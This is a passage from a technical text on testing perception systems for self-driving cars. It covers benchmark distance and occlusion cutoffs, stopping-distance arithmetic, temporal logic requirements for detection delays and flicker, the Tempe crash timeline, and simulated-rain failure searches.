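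A tester who applies KITTI's 25-pixel limit to a different camera can get a very different cutoff distance. Waymo's front camera has an image 1,920 pixels wide and a field of view of about 50 degrees, which gives a focal length of roughly 2,040 pixels, so a car is 25 pixels tall at 122 m. In a simulated image 800 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, the focal length is 400 pixels and the car is 25 pixels tall at only 24 m.

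The usual cutoffs are too short for motorway driving. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and then brakes at a rate b stops within

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 30 + 75 = 105 m. At that distance, a car 1.5 m tall is about 10 pixels tall in a KITTI image, less than half the minimum height for any of KITTI's difficulty levels.

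The next table shows the formula's result for each benchmark's limit. The last column is calculated for a vehicle driving at 108 km/h towards a stationary car that the detector first finds at the limit.

| Rule | Limit for a car 1.5 m tall | Highest speed from which the vehicle can stop | Speed at impact from 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI easy | 27 m | 47 km/h | 108 km/h |
| KITTI moderate and hard | 43 m | 63 km/h | 98 km/h |
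| nuScenes | 50 m | 69 km/h | 92 km/h |
| Waymo lidar labels | 75 m | 89 km/h | 68 km/h |

A detector could miss every car beyond 43 m and still have perfect recall on KITTI. A test that reuses these limits can therefore provide some evidence about city traffic, but none that a vehicle can stop for the end of a motorway traffic jam. Following moving traffic is much easier. If the car ahead drives at a steady 25 m/s and the ego vehicle approaches at 30 m/s, the same formula, applied to the difference in speed, gives only about 7 m.

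These distances slightly overstate the free road between the vehicles, because benchmarks usually measure to the centre of a car. nuScenes measures from the middle of the ego vehicle's rear axle. If the front bumper is 3.5 m ahead of that axle and the other car is 4.5 m long, a distance of 50 m leaves about 44 m of free road. If the other vehicle is a lorry 16 m long, it leaves about 38 m.

Sensor-point rules also remove distant cars. The lidar used for nuScenes has 32 beams, about 1.33 degrees apart, so beyond about 64 m a car 1.5 m tall can fit between two neighbouring beams. Hays and colleagues found that almost half of all objects beyond 50 m had no lidar points. They argue that detecting distant objects is particularly important at motorway speeds because the vehicle needs enough distance to brake.

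Even with a longer cutoff, a detector can miss distant cars and still score well if the test reports only one overall score. In *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection*, Peri (2023) evaluated detection up to 150 m and found that limiting a detector to 100 m could give the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. The detector ignored the farthest objects and could use the computing time for nearer ones. Peri suspects that this works because few labelled objects are that far away. A detector limited to 100 m can't find a stationary car at 105 m, so a test for motorways should report results for distant cars separately.

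Truncation limits, by contrast, remove some of the nearest cars. KITTI's images cover about 41 degrees to each side, so a point one lane over, 3.5 m to the side, is visible only if it is at least 4 m ahead of the camera. When a car cuts in from alongside, more than half of it may be outside the image, and then no KITTI difficulty level requires the detector to find it. This is reasonable for a test of one camera if another test covers the side cameras.

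### Hidden cars in simulated scenes

A simulator can list cars that are fully hidden in the image, as the CARLA sample code in Section 1 does. Human annotators can't label these cars because they see no trace of them. No detector can find a fully hidden car from a single image, so a test that requires it to find every listed car records a false miss.

Even if fully hidden cars are rare, they can cause most of the recorded failures. Suppose 5% of random scenes contain a fully hidden car, and the detector misses a visible car in 2% of the others. About 6.9% of scenes then fail, and 72% of those failures are false. An active sampler would make this worse. A hidden car has no good candidate box, so it gets an extremely low robustness value, and the search moves towards scenes with more cars hidden behind buses.

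In 2019, Scenic could count a hidden car as visible because its visibility test ignored occlusion (Section 1). The test checked only distance and angle, with defaults of 50 m and 360 degrees. Fremont and colleagues required objects to be visible so that each one would affect the rendered image, but a hidden car might not affect it.

The ray tracing in Scenic 3 removes most fully hidden cars, but Scenic's *Visibility System* describes some details that still matter for a test:

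- A single unblocked ray is enough, so a car counts as visible even if only its wing mirror sticks out from behind a van.
- The number of rays is limited, so Scenic can overlook a visible object. If the rays are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 37 cm apart at 105 m and can miss a narrow visible strip of a car. Users can raise the density, or match the rays to the camera's resolution, at the cost of speed.
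- The "visible region" of an object still ignores occlusion. A program that only requires a car to lie in this region can therefore accept a hidden car even in the current version.

For scoring, it's more useful to know how much of the car is visible. A simulator that can label each pixel with the object it shows can render the scene twice, once in full and once with only the car in question. The visible share is then

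$$v=\frac{\text{pixels that show the car in the full scene}}{\text{pixels that show the car when it is alone}}$$

A tester can require the detector to find cars with a visible fraction v of at least, say, 0.4 and ignore the rest. This limit should take the detector's training into account. Caesar and colleagues trained one of their camera detectors only on objects that were within 50 m and at least 40% visible. If that detector misses a car that is 20% visible, the choice of training data may be the cause. The miss still counts as a failure if the vehicle needs to detect that car, but the remedy may be to change the training data.

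### Cutoffs inside the scenario program

A scenario program can exclude cars before scoring begins. In Kim and colleagues' first scenario, a car stands on a traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The whole car must be inside the camera's view, and the car must be in the right half of that view and 5 to 20 m away.

In KITTI's terms, this scenario has no truncation and a distance cutoff of 20 m. The failures, in 34.7% of images, were therefore all on cars within 20 m. They don't show how well the detector finds a car at 40 m, and a vehicle can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at about 38 km/h or less, which is slow for a highway entrance.

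The scenario with two cars limits the distance to 30 m, within which a vehicle travelling at up to 50 km/h can stop. The program places one car a few metres to the side of the other and a little nearer or further away, so that one partly hides the other, but it doesn't control how much. Suppose the centres are 2.5 m apart sideways. Seen from behind, each car is 1.8 m wide and neither hides the other. Seen from the side, each is 4.5 m wide and the front one hides at least 44% of the rear one. A 12 m bus in place of the front car, also seen from the side, would hide the rear car completely.

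The program only requires both vehicles to lie in the visible region, and some of the vehicle models are buses, so a bus could hide the other vehicle. Kim and colleagues' definition of a miss makes no exception for hidden cars. If the game's ground truth listed a car hidden behind a bus, the image would count as a failure whatever the detector did. This could explain some of the 27.7% of failures in this scenario, but the published labels don't distinguish such cases from genuine misses.

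Reports should state a scenario's constraints next to its failure rate. A detector's failure on 34.7% of images means little unless the reader knows that each image showed one car, completely in view, 5 to 20 m away.

### The visible part or the whole car

For a partly hidden car, the tester also has to decide whether the correct box encloses only the visible part or the whole car. Researchers call a box around the whole car an amodal box.

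Sun and colleagues provide both tight and amodal boxes for the Waymo dataset. Annotators drew the tight boxes in the camera images. The amodal boxes, which include any hidden parts of the car, come from supplied software that projects the three-dimensional lidar boxes into the image. Projected boxes rarely fit closely, as Fong and colleagues note, so they aren't a good substitute for tight ones, even when nothing hides the car.

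If a detector is trained on one type of box and tested on the other, it can fail even when it does exactly what it was trained to do. Suppose another car hides a fraction q of a car's width. The box around the visible part then has an IoU of 1 − q with the box around the whole car. If the detector was trained to box the visible part and the test uses whole-car boxes, even a perfect detector fails at an IoU threshold of 0.7 whenever more than 30% of the car's width is hidden. The same happens if the detector was trained to box whole cars and the test uses visible parts.

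The choice also affects size limits. If a wall hides the lower half of a car that is 40 pixels tall, the visible part is 20 pixels tall. KITTI's minimum of 25 pixels would exclude this car if only the visible height counts, but include it if the full height counts.

Boxes around the visible part of a car are fairer for testing a camera detector, because the image doesn't directly show where the hidden part ends. A planner needs a box around the whole car, since the hidden part takes up road too. The tester should use whichever type of box the detector was trained to return. If the detector only returns boxes around visible parts and the vehicle's planner needs whole cars, another component must extend the boxes.

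### Sensors, people or stopping distance

Testers can justify a list of required cars in several ways. The benchmarks mostly exclude what the sensors couldn't resolve. This is fair to the network, because it separates the network's mistakes from the limits of the hardware. It also makes the list depend on the sensor. In the Waymo recordings that Sun and colleagues describe, annotators drew 6.1 million vehicle boxes in the lidar data and 9.0 million in the camera images, although no camera covers the area behind the vehicle. (A car that appears in two images counts twice, so the gap in distinct cars is smaller.)

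If the detector is required to find only the cars its sensors can register, a weaker sensor makes the test easier. When a team replaces its lidar with one that has half as many beams, fewer distant cars return any points, so fewer cars are required. Recall may even rise, and the test can't show that the vehicle has become less safe. A list based on sensor limits is suitable for comparing networks that use the same sensors, but not for deciding whether a vehicle detects enough of the cars around it.

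Another option is to require the detector to find every car a person would see. This doesn't reward poor hardware, and many people would expect a self-driving car to notice at least what a human driver notices. A tester could show the images to a group of people and require the detector to find the cars that most of them find.

KITTI shows why it is useful to check whether people can recognise the cars a detector must find. cvlibs reports that people didn't recognise about 2% of the boxes at KITTI's hard level, which limits recall to 98%, so it provides this level only for reference. In a scenario-based test where each scene had six hard-level cars and any miss failed the scene, a detector as good as those people would fail about 11% of scenes.

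What a person would see is hard to define, though, because it depends on how long they look, whether the picture is still or moving, and whether they look at the image or at the road. One pixel of the KITTI camera covers about 4.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while a person with normal eyesight can resolve details of about 1 arcminute. A car at 105 m is only 10 pixels tall in the image but is easy to see from the driver's seat. A requirement based on what people see in camera images would therefore still leave out cars that the camera captures too poorly for people to see.

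The remaining option is to require the detector to find every car the vehicle might have to stop for. At 108 km/h, this includes all five cars in the example above if they are stationary and in the vehicle's path, and the detector's recall drops to 40%. Only this rule follows from what the vehicle has to do, and it changes with speed, as it should. At 36 km/h, the stopping distance is about 18 m, and even car 1 is just outside it.

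Taken literally, however, the rule also requires the detector to find cars that are completely hidden. No detector can find a stationary car hidden around a blind bend, and the vehicle should have been going slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road. Counting the miss as a detection failure would lead engineers to look for the fault in the wrong component.

For a test meant to support a safety claim, the best starting point is to require the detector to find every car that is within the vehicle's stopping distance and sufficiently visible from the camera's position. The threshold could be that at least 40% of the car is visible, however few pixels it covers. Missing a less visible car within that distance doesn't count as a detection failure, and the scene instead tests whether the vehicle was driving at a safe speed. Cars beyond the stopping distance are ignored, so neither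 missing nor detecting one counts as a failure.

Under this rule, a missed car that is 10 pixels tall counts as a failure even if no network could have found it in that image. The test should record the car's pixel height and number of lidar points with each miss, because if many of the missed cars are under 15 pixels tall, the fix may be a better camera or a lower speed limit instead of more training.

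## How long an error must last

A vehicle's camera records ten or more frames per second, so a detector that misses a car in one frame often finds it again in the next. The rules in Sections 2 to 5 score each frame separately, so they can't distinguish a car that is missed for a moment from one that stays undetected while the vehicle drives towards it.

Suppose a car is in view for 20 frames, at 10 frames per second, and the detector misses it in 4 of them:

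| Sequence | Missed frames | Recall | Longest gap | Distance driven in that gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 13 and 18 | 80% | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| B | 9 to 12 | 80% | 0.4 s | 12 m |

A gap runs from the first missed frame to the next frame with a detection. Recall is the same, but in sequence B the vehicle drives 12 m without detecting the car.

Failing every sequence that contains a miss would be too strict. If a detector misses a car in 1% of frames, independently of the other frames, 87% of 20-second sequences contain at least one miss, but only about two in a million contain four in a row. Real misses aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same mistake. Long runs of misses are therefore much more common than this calculation suggests, and recall doesn't measure how common they are.

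### Errors that only appear over time

Most vehicles pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, a program that links the detections of one object across frames. The linked record is a track. It has an identity number and usually an estimate of the object's speed, which lets the tracker predict the object's position when the detector misses it for a few frames. Five kinds of error only show up over several frames:

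- Late detection: the detector finds an object some time after it came into view.
- Flicker: the detection disappears and returns while the object stays visible.
- Class change: the label switches, for example from "cyclist" to "pedestrian".
- Identity change: the tracker gives an object a new number, or swaps the numbers of two objects.
- Lost track: the tracker deletes the record of an object that is still there.

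The last two are tracker errors, though missed or badly placed boxes often cause them. Testers therefore have to state whether they are scoring the detector's boxes or the tracker's output. A tracker that bridges gaps of up to half a second would hide the gap in sequence B.

### Two requirements with a time limit

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) put time limits on two kinds of detection error using Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about values that change over time. In this notation, □ means "at all times" and ◇ with the subscript [0, t₁] means "at some point within the next t₁ seconds". W means that an object is visible to the sensor, and D means that the system detects it.

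Their requirement R2 is that the system must detect a visible object within time t₁:

$$R2=\Box\big((W\wedge\neg D)\Rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,t_1]}(D\vee\neg W)\big)$$

Tuncali and colleagues require the system to detect any visible, undetected object within t₁ seconds, unless the object goes out of sight first. They do not specify a value for t₁, and the requirement applies separately to each object and sensor.

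With t₁ = 0.3 s, sequence A meets R2 because the detector finds the car again 0.1 s after each miss. Sequence B violates R2 because the first miss is in frame 9 and the detector must find the car by frame 12, but finds it only in frame 13. The limit allows three misses in a row at 10 frames per second and six at 20, so a tester should state it in seconds, not frames.

R3 adds a limit on position errors. E is the distance between an object's true and estimated positions, and ε is the largest acceptable error:

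$$R3=\Box\big((W\wedge(\neg D\vee E>\varepsilon))\Rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,t_1]}(\neg W\vee(D\wedge E<\varepsilon))\big)$$

Under R3, a missed object and a badly placed one both count as poor detections, and no continuous run of poor detections may last longer than t₁. Suppose ε is 1 m, and the detector misses a car in two frames and then places it 1.5 m off in the next two. The 0.2 s gap is short enough for R2, but the poor detection lasts 0.4 s in total, which is too long for R3. Any sequence that meets R3 also meets R2 with the same t₁.

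Both requirements have loopholes. A detector that finds a car in only every fourth frame at 10 frames per second always meets R2, even though its recall is 25%, so the test also needs a minimum recall. The clock also restarts whenever the object goes out of sight. If a car drives behind a row of trees and is never visible for more than 0.3 s at a time, R2 never requires the system to detect it. R2 can also be too strict at the end of a recording, where a single miss in the last frame violates it because the detector has no later frame in which to recover. The tester should therefore exclude time windows that the end of the recording cuts short.

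For a search, R2 also needs a robustness value. The rules from Section 1 give one, with a minimum for "at all times" and a maximum for "at some point". If s is the highest confidence among boxes that fit the car, θ is the confidence threshold and the car stays visible throughout, the value is

$$\rho=\min_t\;\max_{t'\in[t,\,t+t_1]}\big(s(t')-\theta\big)$$

If θ is 0.50 and the scores in the four missed frames of sequence B are 0.31, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.38, then ρ is −0.03, because the highest score is 0.03 below θ. A tester could instead subtract the longest gap from t₁, which gives −0.1 s for sequence B and 0.2 s for sequence A. A sampler that uses ρ searches for low-confidence frames, while one that uses the time difference searches for long gaps.

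### Choosing the time limit

For the first detection of a car, the limit can come from the stopping distance in Section 5. If the car comes into view at distance V, the vehicle drives at speed v and its stopping distance is d, the system can take at most

$$t_1=\frac{V-d}{v}$$

Suppose a stationary car comes into view at 120 m. At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 105 m, so the limit is 0.5 s. At 25 m/s the stopping distance is 77 m, so the limit is 1.7 s. If the car comes into view at 105 m and the vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, the limit is zero. A detection 0.4 s late then leaves the vehicle 12 m less than it needs to stop, and it hits the car at 43 km/h. The same delay is harmless if the car comes into view at 200 m.

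Once the vehicle has a track, the limit on an error's duration depends on how well the tracker predicts the vehicle's motion while detections are missing. A tracker that assumes constant speed is wrong as soon as the car ahead brakes. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the predicted position is off by 0.5 m after 0.4 s. After 0.9 s, it is off by 2.4 m and the estimated speed is 5.4 m/s too high.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a limit calculated for one vehicle approaching a stopped car. Its tracker loses an object after 9 missed detections in a row, and 5 more lead to a crash. At 10 frames per second, 9 misses would last 0.9 s and all 14 would last 1.4 s. The study still treats even one miss in the area ahead of the vehicle as hazardous. This makes sense for a warning system, which has to react before the ninth miss, but as a pass-or-fail rule it would fail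 many sequences that end safely.

Shorter gaps can also be dangerous. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle braked late when the car ahead disappeared from its perception for more than 0.4 s, and some runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car ahead reappeared, partly because the controller treated it as a new object. A controller that recognized it as the same car might tolerate a longer gap.

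### Measuring late detection

R2 only determines whether a delay is too long, but several studies measure the delay itself. *CaTDet* (2018) counts the frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection. It argues that the first detection matters most because it determines the response time. Downstream software can often fill a gap in the middle of a sequence, but an error at the beginning is much harder to repair.

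A detector that returns boxes everywhere has no delay, so *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) compares the average delay of different methods at the same rate of false alarms. If a method never finds an object, the paper assigns the longest possible delay, from the object's first frame to its last. An object that appears briefly and is missed can therefore get a shorter delay than one that is found. A car that is visible for 5 frames and never found gets a delay of 4 frames, while a car that is visible for 100 frames and found after 10 gets a delay of 10. A safety test should count the first car separately as a miss.

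Computing time adds to the delay. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) divides the total delay into the time needed to process an image and the video time that passes before the method decides an object is there, and notes that researchers have studied the second part much less. Suppose one detector needs 20 ms per image but finds a car four frames late, and another needs 90 ms but is only one frame late. At 10 frames per second, the total delays are 0.42 s and 0.19 s, so the second detector reports the car first.

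*Advancing Frame-Dropping in Multi-Object Tracking-by-Detection Systems Through Event-Based Detection Triggering* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in a tracking system that skips some frames. When a vehicle came out from behind an obstruction, the original system first detected it in frame 940. After the researchers added a quick check of the camera image, the system detected it in frame 936, which is 0.4 s earlier at 10 frames per second. The check takes only about 0.01 s.

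In a simulation, the tester also has to decide when to start timing. Suppose a car 4.5 m long comes out from behind a building at 5 m/s. The first 40% of the car takes 0.36 s to appear. If timing starts at the first visible pixel and the limit is 0.3 s, a detector that finds the car as soon as 40% of it is visible fails. Timing should therefore start when the car meets the visibility rule from Section 5.

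### Measuring stability

A detector can find a car in every frame and still give a false picture of the car's movement. Suppose the box is 0.2 m too far left in one frame and 0.2 m too far right in the next. Seen from above, each box has an IoU of 0.8 with a car 1.8 m wide, so both match at a threshold of 0.7. But if the frames are 0.1 s apart, the car appears to have moved 0.4 m sideways at 4 m/s. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in which shaking boxes made a stationary vehicle look as if it was about to merge into traffic.

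Their Stability Index compares two consecutive detections of the same object. It first removes the object's real movement by expressing each predicted box relative to its ground-truth box. It then calculates separate IoU values for the change in position, size and heading, with the other two properties held equal. The heading value is 0 if the two headings differ by 45 degrees or more. With S for each of these values, the index is

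$$SI=S_{\text{confidence}}\times\frac{S_{\text{position}}+S_{\text{size}}+S_{\text{heading}}}{3}$$

The confidence value is 1 minus the ratio of the change in confidence to the range between the detector's 1st and 99th confidence percentiles. Dividing by this range keeps a detector from looking stable only because its scores lie close together.

For the shaking box, the position value is 1.4/2.2 = 0.64 and the size and heading values are 1, so the three average 0.88. If the confidence also drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and the detector's usual range is 0.8, the confidence value is 0.75. The index is then 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66, although both boxes pass a frame-by-frame test.

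Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the stability index and average precision across detectors on the Waymo dataset, so a tester can't infer one from the other. Using more varied training images and giving the network several frames at once, two common ways to improve accuracy, did little for stability. Penalising frame-to-frame changes in the error during training raised the CenterPoint detector's index for vehicles from 80.5 to 86.0 out of 100.

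The index measures changes in the error, not its size, so a box that is 1 m too far away in every frame gets a perfect score.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) reports that existing models for recognising traffic signs lost 20 to 30 percentage points of average precision when tested on continuous video instead of selected images. Adding a step that takes a majority vote over the last five labels in a track, and keeps a label once the evidence for it is strong, raised classification accuracy by 10.6 points. But after five wrong labels, a majority vote needs three correct ones to change, so smoothing delays the correction by two classifications. A test that measured only flicker would reward ever stronger smoothing, which is one reason to measure delay as well.

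Other recent measures also use more than one frame. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) is about networks that divide the space around a vehicle into small cubes and mark each one as free or occupied. Its score measures how much the cubes change between frames, separately for moving and static objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) combines single-frame scores into scores for whole tracks. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time in a danger score (see Section 8).

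### Checking consistency without ground truth

Applying R2 and R3 requires knowing which objects are really there. On recorded drives without annotations, a tester can still check whether the detector's outputs are consistent with each other. For example, a parked car's label shouldn't change to "cyclist", and a lorry's detected position shouldn't jump across the road between two frames.

Signal Temporal Logic is awkward for such rules because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds two things. A rule can begin with "for every object in this frame", and it can store the frame in which it picked an object, so that it can compare the object's class or confidence with later values. The rule that an object must keep its class looks like this:

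$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\;\Box\,\forall id_2.\;\big(id_1=id_2\Rightarrow C(id_1)=C(id_2)\big)$$

Here C is the class, and @x stores the frame in which the rule picked the first object. If an object in a later frame has the same identity number, it must have the same class.

TQTL can't describe shapes or overlaps, so it can't express a rule such as "every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point". *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can describe both. In STPL, a tester can also require that a car's boxes in successive frames overlap, or that an object that leaves the image on the right re-enter from the right if it returns within a second.

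One of their rules gives a newly detected object one second to get a class, which it must then keep until it disappears. In their test on six KITTI frames, 0.04 s apart, SqueezeDet labelled a cyclist correctly in the first two frames, as a pedestrian in the third and as a cyclist again in the fourth, so the sequence violates the rule.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the class must be right in at least 4 of 5 frames. The cyclist fails this too, with 3 correct labels in the first five frames. If the rule is applied to misses instead of labels, sequence A from the start of this section passes because every run of five frames contains exactly one miss, while sequence B fails because frames 8 to 12 contain four. The tester has to check every run of five frames. If the check uses separate blocks (frames 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on), misses in frames 5 and 6 fall into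 different blocks, and both blocks can pass. Checking whether a label is right also requires ground truth. Without it, a program can only check that 4 of 5 labels agree.

Another rule limits drops in confidence. An object's confidence may not fall by more than 10% of its value within the next two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate drops below 10 per second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example with three frames:

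| Frame | Confidence | Lowest confidence allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The value of 0.64 is acceptable compared with frame 1 but not with frame 2. If the value in frame 2 had been 0.70, the sequence would have passed, so the detector fails because its confidence was higher in that frame. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, it found the object in all three frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider the rule too strict and offer a version that compares later values only with the value in an object's first frame. This sequence passes that version.

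These rules depend on correct identity numbers. In the KITTI example, the researchers assigned the numbers by hand and note that a number doesn't always follow the same object. In the fifth frame, the cyclist's number is on a narrower box labelled "pedestrian", which had a different number one frame earlier. A program would report another class change, although the two boxes had different labels all along. The researchers also describe linking boxes without identity numbers when they overlap and have the same class. But such a rule can't find class changes, because a change of class breaks the link.

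A program can also run such checks while the vehicle is driving. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, connected a monitor to the CARLA simulator and tested it with two rules:

- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and isn't near the edge of the image, it must have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

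With ten objects in view, checking a frame took about 0.6 ms, which is fast enough for use on a vehicle. The experiment measured only computing time, so it doesn't show how many real errors the rules find or how many false alarms they cause.

Both rules can raise false alarms. A car that comes out from behind a bus violates the first rule if the detector finds it immediately with a confidence of 0.85. A runner whose box is 0.5 m wide and who moves sideways at 4 m/s violates the second rule at 10 frames per second, because correct boxes in consecutive frames overlap by only 20%. The first rule can also miss errors. It checks objects in the current frame only against earlier frames, so it does not flag a car that disappears from the output and never returns.

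The main weakness of all these checks is that they miss consistent errors. A detector that never finds a certain parked car, or always labels a lorry as a bus, violates none of the consistency rules above. R2 and R3 should therefore come first in a simulator, where the correct boxes are available. Consistency rules are more useful on the road and for finding errors in the ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistent labels in KITTI by running their program on its annotations as if they were a detector's output.

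### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the vehicle was travelling at about 70 km/h when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 s before impact.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
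|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
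| 1.2 s | bicycle | into the vehicle's path |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash, so it would have passed a test that only required it to detect an object there. The class changes were harmful because, after each one, the software predicted movement without using the object's earlier positions. As a result, it usually treated the pedestrian as stationary. When the class stayed vehicle or bicycle for a moment, it predicted that the object would follow the lane. Until 1.2 s before impact, it did not predict that the object would continue across the road.

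By then it was too late to stop, because the software limited braking to 7 m/s², which requires about 27 m at that speed, and only about 22 m remained. At 3.9 s before impact, the vehicle was 74 m away and needed about 29 m to stop. STPL's class rule would have reported a violation no later than 3.8 s before impact, when the label began to alternate.

The class changes were one of several causes. The software also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, it suppressed braking for one second after recognising the emergency, and the operator was looking down at a phone. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which would probably have made the same sequence of labels less dangerous. To decide how many class changes are acceptable, a tester therefore needs to know how the tracker handles them.

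### Searching for lost tracks and wrong predictions in rain

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues searched for failures that develop over a sequence. They added simulated rain to the lidar data from 123 clear-weather nuScenes scenes, each 20 s long. Rain removes some points, shifts others and adds false ones where the laser hits a drop. The altered data went to a detector (PointPillars), then to a tracker, then to a network that predicts where each vehicle will go.

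The researchers defined two kinds of failure. A tracking failure is a position error above 2 m or a lost track. A prediction failure is a predicted endpoint more than 15 m from the real end of the vehicle's path. In the rain experiments, the predictor had five attempts, and the researchers counted a failure only if all five endpoints were more than 15 m off. They left out failures that also occurred without rain.

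Their guided search looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. They compared it with random search and with an attack that removes the lidar points a detector relies on most.

| Method | Rain | Failures that count | Scenes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point removal | none | tracking or prediction | 69.1% |
| Random search | 20 to 40 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 25.1% |
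| Guided search | 20 to 40 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 51.2% |
| Random search | 5 to 15 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 22.1% |
| Guided search | 5 to 15 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 31.7% |
| Random search | 5 to 15 mm/h | prediction only | 21.9% |
| Guided search | 5 to 15 mm/h | prediction only | 29.3% |

Point removal has the highest rate, but it is the least realistic method. On average it removed 8.1% of the points on the vehicle involved in the failure, compared with about 0.04% for guided search in heavy rain. It found no prediction failures, because a predictor can't make a prediction for a vehicle the detector never finds.

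Every failure in the first five rows was a tracking failure. Poor detections usually broke the track before a wrong prediction could develop, and the search stopped when the track broke. In the milder rain, counting only prediction failures lowered the guided search's rate only slightly, from 31.7% to 29.3%, but produced a completely different set of failures. A tester who accepts either kind of failure in one search may therefore never see a prediction failure.

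In one of the prediction failures, the ego vehicle was waiting at a traffic light when the car to its left drove off straight ahead. With the simulated rain, the car seemed to turn right into the ego vehicle's lane, which could have caused unnecessary hard braking.

Under the definition of a tracking failure, a position error above 2 m counts immediately, as in R3 with t₁ = 0, but a lost track counts only when the tracker drops it. The number of missed frames before that happens depends on the tracker's settings. A tracker that allows more missed frames will have fewer lost tracks, even if the detector is no better.

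A separate single-vehicle example shows why some errors shouldn't get a grace period. As the vehicle turned left and gradually disappeared behind another object, the search removed 15 lidar points from its front in a single frame. The detector then reversed the vehicle's heading by almost 180 degrees, and the predictor expected it to drive in the opposite direction. The attack that targets important points removed 112 over the whole sequence, and the detector never found the vehicle. Delecki and colleagues picked this vehicle by hand and removed points at random instead of simulating rain, so the example shows that one bad frame can cause a wrong prediction, but not how often such reversals happen. R2 would pass this frame because the detector found the vehicle and plain IoU ignores a reversed heading (Section 2). A time limit of 0.3 s is therefore reasonable for a missed box but too long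 for a reversed heading.

Delecki and colleagues chose 15 m to catch cases where the predicted intention is clearly wrong, but they write that in practice such thresholds "should be decided by vehicle manufacturers and policy makers". Whoever decides will probably need separate limits for position errors along the road and across it. An error of 2 m along the road makes little difference for a car 60 m ahead, but the same error to the side places a car that is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane in the next one.

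## Errors that lead to a collision or to needless braking

A miss or a misplaced box is a component-level failure, because one part of the vehicle produced a wrong output. A system-level failure is wrong behaviour by the whole vehicle, such as hitting a car or braking hard on an empty road. Under a system-level definition, a detector error counts only if it causes such behaviour. To check this, testers run the detector in a closed loop, where its output drives the simulated vehicle and so affects the detector's next inputs.

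The number of possible runs is enormous, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels alone can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million forms, and each could occur at any speed and distance. Testers can't learn anything about the detector from most of these runs, because its output wouldn't affect whether the vehicle stops in time.

### Where a detection error can cause a collision

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search by first analysing the braking system and the neural network separately. Their network looks at a whole image and decides whether it contains a car. It draws no boxes, so with a car ahead, its only possible error is to overlook it. The method has five steps:

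1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier, which always recognises the car. Simulate the braking system from many starting speeds and distances, and record which ones are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images that fit these starting conditions and that the real network gets wrong.
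5. Run the complete system with the real network from those conditions, and check whether it crashes.

If U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier, and U⁻ the set that is safe with the always-wrong one, the region of uncertainty is

$$U_{rou}=U^{+}\setminus U^{-}$$

To illustrate such a region, suppose a vehicle has a radar with a range of 30 m and a camera with a longer range. Its reaction time is 1 s and it brakes at 6 m/s², as in Section 5. With a perfect classifier, the vehicle starts reacting to a stationary car as soon as the run begins, whereas with one that is always wrong, it starts reacting only when the car comes within 30 m.

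| Distance at the start | Highest safe speed, perfect classifier | Highest safe speed, always-wrong classifier | Region of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 44 km/h | 44 km/h | none |
| 40 m | 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 to 60 km/h |
| 60 m | 77 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 to 77 km/h |

At 40 km/h, a miss is harmless from all three distances. At 90 km/h, the vehicle hits the car even with a perfect classifier.

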